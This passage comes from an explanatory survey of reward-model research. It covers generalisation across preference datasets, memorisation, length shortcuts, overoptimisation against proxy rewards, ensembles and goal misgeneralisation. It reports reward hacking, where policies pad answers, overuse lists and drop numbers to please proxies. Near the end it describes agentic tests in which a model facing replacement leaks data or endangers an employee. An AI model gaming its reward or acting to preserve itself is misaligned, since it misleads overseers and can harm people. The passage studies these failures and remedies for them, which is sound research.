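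*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tries to predict which transfers will work. It trains reward models on several datasets, tests them all on UltraFeedback, and relates their accuracy to two quantities. The first is the margin, which is the size of the score gaps that the reward model learned. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons link up the responses in the test. Connectivity is a form of the coverage condition from the mathematical results that a developer can calculate for real data. Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF produced fairly large margins but had low connectivity to UltraFeedback, and reward models trained on them did worse than one trained on a third dataset, SHP.

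### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in a harder case, where people have to judge work they can't fully evaluate. This may become more common, and researchers imitate it by having a small model label data for a larger one. If the larger model, the student, ends up better than its supervisor, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Le and colleagues trained the small model on the original labels for half the training data, used it to label the other half, and trained the student only on those labels.

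Le and colleagues define three measures:

- **Raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on held-back data from the training dataset.
- **Out-of-distribution gain** is the same difference on a dataset that neither model trained on.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student fell below its supervisor on the training dataset.

The figures below are for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and then tested on Anthropic Helpful, in percentage points.

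| Method | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the weak labels | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Extra loss that encourages confident predictions | −2.12 | 8.06 | 5.94 |
| SEAM, in which the strong model writes rationales for the weak labeller | −15.67 | 9.95 | −5.72 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 8.19 |

SEAM gained the most on the new dataset but lost almost 16 points on the old one, which shows why the net score is useful. But all three measures are relative to the supervisor, which got only 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. The plainly trained student got 54.4%, and even the method with the best net score in the table got only 61.2%.

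Representation anchoring is the repair that Le and colleagues propose. They suspect that pretraining gives a model features that are useful for judging text in general, and that training on one preference dataset replaces these with features peculiar to that dataset. To limit the damage, they keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and run it on the same responses during training. The student then minimises

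preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' internal activations

The method compares the student's final-layer activations with those of a copy of the original model, using only the response tokens, and discards the copy after training. Of the three values tried for λ, the smallest, 0.0001, worked best. Larger values kept the student so close to the original that it learned less from the labels. Plain training, with λ set to zero, also did worse, so a slight restraint seems to help.

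Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Simpler ways to limit how much training changes the model, such as stopping early, helped less overall. A penalty on changes to the model's weights produced a larger gain than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9), but only half as large a gain on Anthropic Helpful.

Anchoring failed when Le and colleagues trained a Qwen model on HelpSteer3 and tested it on Anthropic Helpful. The supervisor and the plainly trained student both scored 59.4%, while the anchored student scored 56.8%. Changing the anchoring strength or the layer didn't fix this. A Qwen model of the student's size trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels from the same dataset would not have solved the problem either.

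On unfamiliar datasets, students trained without anchoring fell an average of 6.37 points short of models trained on the target dataset, and anchored students fell 5.45 points short. Even with the original labels, the shortfall was 5.22 points. Anchoring removed most of the extra loss from weak supervision, but the larger loss from changing datasets remained.

Staying close to the pretrained model may also preserve traits the developer doesn't want. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data.

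In Le and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor labels data like its own training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, study supervisors that label unfamiliar data. They first trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student trained on those labels performed worse than the supervisor.

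Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with cases on which all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. In one preference experiment, the supervisors learned from helpfulness comparisons and then labelled harmlessness comparisons. Across their preference tasks, Jeon and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. The student usually gave most weight to the best supervisor, without information about which one that was. However, the method depends on at least one supervisor being reliable. Supervisors that differ only in their random starting weights could easily make the same mistake, and the student would then learn it from the cases it starts with.

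### Training for a known destination

Sometimes a developer has text from the domain where a reward model will be used, but no preference labels for it. Wu and Choudhury, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), combine such text with labelled preferences from another domain to train a reward model with two outputs. One output learns the preferences. The other, called a critic, estimates how far apart the two domains are in the model's internal representation, and training adjusts the representation to shrink that distance. If the critic can no longer tell English text from Korean, for instance, a score learned on English should be more likely to work on Korean.

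The gains were moderate. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer between languages, from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from clean text to noisy text, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with a few examples in place of a full dataset. For transfer from simple tasks to complex ones, the correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56.

The method assumes that people in both domains prefer the same things. If they don't, making the domains look alike could remove information the reward model needs to treat them differently. The method also requires text from the target domain, so it can't prepare a reward model for an unforeseen change.

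Training a reward model on several domains can raise or lower its accuracy outside them. *RM-OPD* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a number. On a chat test outside the three training domains, reinforcement learning on a mixture of those domains lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 58.1%, while training a specialist for each domain and then combining them raised it to 61.0%. But on one creative writing test, the model trained on the mixture scored 67.7% and the combined specialists scored 65.0%.

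### What reward models memorise

These transfer tests measure how much accuracy a reward model loses, but they give little information about what it learned instead of the intended rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approach this by measuring how much each comparison depends on having been in the training data. For a given pair of responses,

counterfactual memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was held out

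A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that reward models trained on the pair give the human choice, minus the average for reward models not trained on it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. If both are 0.9, the score is zero because the models could predict the choice from other examples. The score is also zero if both are 0.2, so interpreting it requires looking at each average separately.

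Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data. Each pair of responses was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. They kept each person's comparisons together, so the held-out pairs always came from people whose judgments were not in that model's training data. They did this for two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 chat models. The part of the Community Alignment dataset they used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and all the responses came from a single model.

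Verhoeven and colleagues found that the pairs reward models memorised were largely the easy ones, where people strongly preferred one response. Ideally, a model would learn general rules for these pairs and memorise only the exceptions. The models became very confident about the easy pairs after training on them, but a strong human preference made little difference to accuracy on pairs they hadn't seen. The training loss for PRISM encouraged a wider score gap where people's ratings were further apart, which may explain part of this, but the same pattern appeared in the other dataset, whose loss had no such term.

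In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which chat model had written the responses. The reward models had learned to favour the style of particular chat models, mostly ones that people also tended to favour. When a usually popular model gave the worse answer, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair. This shortcut is useful within PRISM, but it isn't reliable for responses from chat models outside the 21 in PRISM.

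In the Community data, reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models were memorising a feature of how the dataset was collected. These people may instead have had somewhat different preferences, in which case the reward models still failed to generalise, but to new judges.

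With length and compliance, the reward models had the opposite problem, which Verhoeven and colleagues call overgeneralisation. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more complex answer and the one that did what the user asked. They usually had to memorise the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

These results have several limitations. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-back data peaked after one. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model and found the same patterns, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. This suggests the results hold at that size, but many reward models are much larger. The links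 to style and length are correlations, since nobody altered those features while holding everything else fixed.

### Length, refusals and other shortcuts

*DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that predict the right answer in the training distribution but don't match the intended task. Response length is the best-known example. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response was the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, but in 43% of Anthropic Harmless pairs and 34% of RAIL pairs. A rule that always picked the longer response would therefore do better than guessing on the helpfulness data and much worse than guessing on RAIL.

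The direction of length bias depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models scored longer answers markedly lower in mathematics. A developer who had read only about chat models might correct for length in the wrong direction.

Correcting a reward model's length bias can do harm, because length sometimes matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Length also tends to occur with other features that carry some information about quality, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user, and a reward model that is stopped from using length may rely more on those. *DynaCF* notes that many existing remedies need someone to name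 the shortcut in advance.

Benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, for surface features that predict the correct answer. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly. In the Focus section, length and formatting distinguished the rejected responses. The search found no such feature in the questions about following precise instructions, though there may be features it couldn't express. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of this benchmark with rules that would fail elsewhere. A high score is better evidence of generalisation when the developer has checked that crude rules score badly.

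### People who want different things

Most of these tests assume that one response is better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best response depends on what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, such as how formal, technical or brief they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the most suitable of the four. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty, detailed one goes with a request from someone explaining the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

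Zhou and Li tested 24 models on picking the right response out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The most accurate model, at 49.27%, was Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank the responses. The best purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 49.16% with only eight billion parameters. When the models had to choose between two responses, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time, the best accuracy was 70%.

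The two leading models differed much more when Zhou and Li rephrased the prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time, and the much larger Qwen model only 16% of the time. Since rephrasing didn't change the preference, most of those changes in ranking must be mistakes.

RMGAP also supports the older result about DPO. Zhou and Li compared a reward model and a DPO policy from the same family, Tulu 3. The reward model picked the right response 39% of the time, while the DPO policy's implicit score picked it 31% of the time.

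The results do not show that reward models fail on half of all users, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the items by hand. Scores were lowest on reasoning problems, where correct answers leave little room for differences of style, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 42% on these. But the test is easier than real use in one way, because each prompt makes clear what the user wants. A new user with unusual tastes may give no such hint, and the reward model then has to rely on what its original raters liked.

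*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that training a separate reward model for each known group isn't enough, because people from outside those groups will eventually turn up. It proposes giving the reward model a few of a new person's choices so it can adapt without retraining. Specialised data do help when the group is known. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on judgments about what is appropriate in particular cultures. These models chose better responses to cultural questions than general reward models did, including much larger ones.

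A reward model may also treat people differently when it shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or sex mentioned in a prompt and used a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 to score the same response with each prompt. The score was systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. A bonus that was the same for every response wouldn't change which response scored highest. But the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which would encourage a policy to answer the two groups differently.

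### Whether test accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mostly because they hope it will lead to a better policy. Accuracy is a reasonable guide for best-of-N, where the reward model chooses among several responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly indicated how useful a reward model would be for this. Le and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale when they used their Llama reward models to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The anchored model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best response 48.9% of the time, against 45.2% for the plainly trained one, so its advantage on pairs carried over to sets of four.

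Benchmark rankings predict reward models' performance in use less well when the benchmark tests individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with how well those models performed in use. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For the two alternative benchmarks, it was 0.14 or below.

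*RewardBench 2* concludes that good reward model accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning in general. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models that had similar scores on standard benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy under the same conditions, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation during training mattered more.

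Benchmarks predict policy quality poorly partly because their prompts differ from those used to train the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured reward models' accuracy on the policy's training prompts and on RewardBench 2, with the same standard of correctness for both. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would produce the better policy, and its correlation with policy quality was negative. A measure that separates harmful ranking errors from harmless ones also improved prediction. This fits the earlier example of the flaw in one response in 1,000, where the harm depended on the direction of the error.

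A developer can therefore learn more from a test on the prompts that the policy will train on, especially if the test includes responses from the current policy. But no test set fixed in advance can include all the responses that the policy will later produce.

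## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward

To study how optimisation changes a policy's responses, researchers run the optimisation and evaluate the responses at each stage. Asking people to judge them would take a huge number of labels, so most of these experiments use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the experimenter trains a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels and then optimises the policy against the proxy. Because the gold model can easily score any response, the experimenter can track both rewards during optimisation. Overoptimisation begins when the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

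### The rise and fall of gold reward

This design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. If d is that square root, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

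best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at the start, and a larger β makes it turn down earlier. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing the best of 8,192 gains only 0.83. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

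Random noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises slowly, but not why it falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation moves the responses outside the proxy's training distribution.

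Larger proxies and more data both reduced overoptimisation, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that these policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that the trends may not hold for policies that can.

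DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted DPO-style methods well. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

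Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model and tests it.

In the model, there is a large stock of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and nobody knows the rewards or the future prompt when choosing the pairs. The policy then picks a relevant response using the comparisons. K is the limit on its average KL divergence from a base policy that has no information about the rewards. However the policy uses the data, its expected gain over μ obeys

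gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of two upper limits, one set by the KL budget and the other by the data.

The proof of the first ceiling uses a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence of that distribution from a second one, plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. Under the optimised policy, the average of f is t × gain. The base policy chooses without regard to rewards, so its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

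t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2). The gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).

For the second ceiling, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which the reward of any compared and relevant response exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

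The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. So e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over the compared and relevant responses. The average of that total is at most 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is at most the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

t × gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

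This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same step gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither half of the proof depends on whether the labels are noisy.

Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. For best-of-N sampling, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8.0 when N is 8,192.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM) | K | Ceiling on gain, in standard deviations | Which limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
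| 600 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.3 | Data |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 | KL budget |

With 600 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once N passes about 34. The two limits are equal at about 150,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data would help only if K also rose. Even with no limit on K, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise the ceiling only from 4.2 to 4.3. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

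They also prove that M comparisons can achieve a gain of the same general form if they cover every pair among about √(2M) responses. This gain can still be far below the ceiling. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the method ranks 774 responses, of which about eight are relevant to a typical prompt. Picking the best of those eight gains about 1.4 standard deviations, while the ceiling is 4.0.

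The theorem limits how far gold reward can rise but doesn't imply that it will fall. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. With an actual reward model, gold reward can fall because the model may give unfamiliar responses scores that are far too high.

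### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and arranged them in 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 unseen prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N they tried.

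They repeated this with "tilting", which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting approximates the best policy under a KL penalty without training a policy. They also trained some proxies on noisy labels. Drawing these labels from the Bradley-Terry formula changed about a third of them.

They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peaks. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

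| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, √log M fits barely better with exact labels and slightly worse with noisy ones, and neither difference is statistically significant. For the larger proxies, √log M fits significantly better when the labels are exact. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range. They also give fairly similar forecasts. For a further thousandfold increase in data, √log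 M predicts an additional gain 0.85 times the gain seen across the whole experiment, and log M predicts 1.1 times.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The benefit they attribute to more comparisons therefore includes the benefit of more varied prompts. They also used the gold reward on the test prompts to find the best N, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

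A more basic problem is that the comparisons included none of the responses to the 128 test prompts. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, the comparisons would have carried no information about those responses, and no proxy would have gained anything. The proxies did gain, so they must have relied on features that the new responses shared with the old ones. In the theory, p represents this kind of generalisation, but Aouad and colleagues don't estimate it, and the value of 0.01 above is only illustrative. Their formula predicts how the gain grows with data for a given degree of generalisation, but not how well a reward model will generalise.

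### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried optimising the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. To imitate disagreement among raters, they also ran experiments with a quarter of the labels wrong.

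With best-of-N, neither the lowest score nor the penalised average led to any overoptimisation, even at N = 12,500. The plain average led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

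Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. These had very similar accuracy on held-back data, but when used to choose the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data was therefore a poor guide to which responses a reward model would select.

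Ensembles helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, best-of-N with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. However, the ensembles didn't prevent some errors because every member rewarded them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a summariser trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

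Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal shared errors. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the average score's error = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × variance of u

Adding reward models shrinks the second part of the error but does not change c, and c does not affect how much the models disagree. If every reward model scores a response two points too high, their scores are the same as they would be if the response were two points better. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

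In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies that their errors had an average correlation of roughly 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be more independent than this suggests, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all the others.

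Another experiment compared ways of combining five judges to choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. No other method was significantly better. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so these figures may not apply to stronger systems. Still, weighting the judges differently seems unlikely to make up for errors they share.

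### Pessimism and stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, a rough form of pessimism, had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold reward reached at any given KL divergence, though they suspect this result depends on their training settings. Stopping early works only if the developer knows when gold reward has peaked. The proxy score doesn't reveal the peak because it keeps rising, so the developer needs new human judgments during training.

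A stronger form of pessimism replaces the KL penalty. Under that penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a badly overestimated response can crowd out the rest. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes an argument that the KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably, and a proposal to use a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. Under the chi-squared penalty, a response's weight grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold.

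Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty when choosing among sampled responses. They prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows, whereas their pessimistic method doesn't. In their experiments on school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's levelled off.

Pessimism doesn't repair the reward model, however. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any method that samples responses and scores them with an imperfect reward model, there are cases where the loss compared with a good policy is at least

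¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses. C measures coverage, and is larger when the starting policy rarely produces the responses the good policy would choose. If the good policy chooses evenly among the best 1% of the starting policy's responses, C is 100. With this C, a typical error ε of 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1 can produce a loss of at least 0.25. A more accurate reward model or a better starting policy can reduce this loss, but more computation can't remove it.

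### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes by collecting new comparisons of the policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a gold model to compare the latest policy's responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it.

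The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. After one round, strong optimisation pushed gold reward below its starting level, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest labels also helped a lot, even though the proxy then had no more data than in the first round. The benefit therefore came partly from which responses were labelled, not just from how many.

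Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original policy and optimised it against the improved proxy. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better proxy. A developer who discovers that a reward model was faulty may therefore have to discard the policy trained on it as well.

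In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model had 100 additional output networks to estimate its uncertainty, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair of responses on which these networks' predictions varied most. Earlier methods of this kind improved at first and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse.

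With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and also judged the final policies.

Requesting labels for the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions vary most can miss errors that the networks share. If all 100 networks wrongly favour lists, their predictions won't vary much on a pair that differs only in whether it uses a list, so the algorithm is unlikely to request a label for it. Choosing some pairs at random would catch more of these errors but would need more labels.

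### What a gold model cannot reveal about human judgment

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far people's labels may depart from what people want, as Gao and colleagues point out about their own design. A rater may choose an answer that only appears correct, just as people were fooled by the robotic hand that seemed to be grasping an object. This kind of error can't occur in a gold-model experiment, because the gold score is correct by definition.

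A gold model also applies one fixed standard, whereas human raters get tired, change their minds and belong to groups with different tastes. Experimenters can add random errors to the gold model's labels, as Coste and colleagues did. Random errors tend to cancel out with more data, but a systematic bias, such as a preference for confident falsehoods, would not.

The gold model is also a learned reward model, so optimisation can push responses outside its training distribution. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue length, the experiment will count longer answers as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when they evaluated the same policies with two models. A large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies detected less reward hacking than a separate language model that was not trained on those data.

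The choice of gold model can change which responses count as better. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two judges from different model families. The correlation was 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers rely most on human preferences. On those prompts, the two judges tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

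## Experiments on which rule a model takes from ambiguous examples

To find out which rule a model learned, researchers train it on data that two rules fit equally well, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. Gold-model experiments don't reveal the learned rule. Goodman used grue, and Kripke quus, to pose the same problem of two rules fitting the same data, but the experiments on models use ordinary rules, such as "go to the coin" and "go right".

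### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early example. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

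The reward was correct throughout, since an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. The fault was in the policy, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests only in English. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent would have died or got stuck. They think misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

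In some experiments, it isn't clear which behaviour would be wrong. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

One training run can also produce two different wrong rules. The algorithm trains the policy alongside a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials, and each time it ran through and kept going. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the policy had learned something like "go right".

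Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. Both remedies require someone to notice that the coin is always at the right-hand end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned the intended goal by training further on levels with moved coins, without receiving reward information from those levels. This method needs no new labels, but the agent still needs experience of the new conditions.

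### Reading the reasons before the examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which rule a model learns without adding examples that separate the candidate rules. They added a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it.

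In their simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues used chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from caring about affordability, from favouring things associated with America, or just from liking those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese transcripts.

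The two models differed on subjects that the transcripts never mentioned. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not given the cheese training showed weaker versions of these values.

The more practical experiment used agentic misalignment tests, in which the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification on self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single conversations in which the assistant followed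 the specification, with its reasoning written out. They contained no long agentic tasks like those in the tests.

| Model | Harmful actions before training | After fine-tuning only | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
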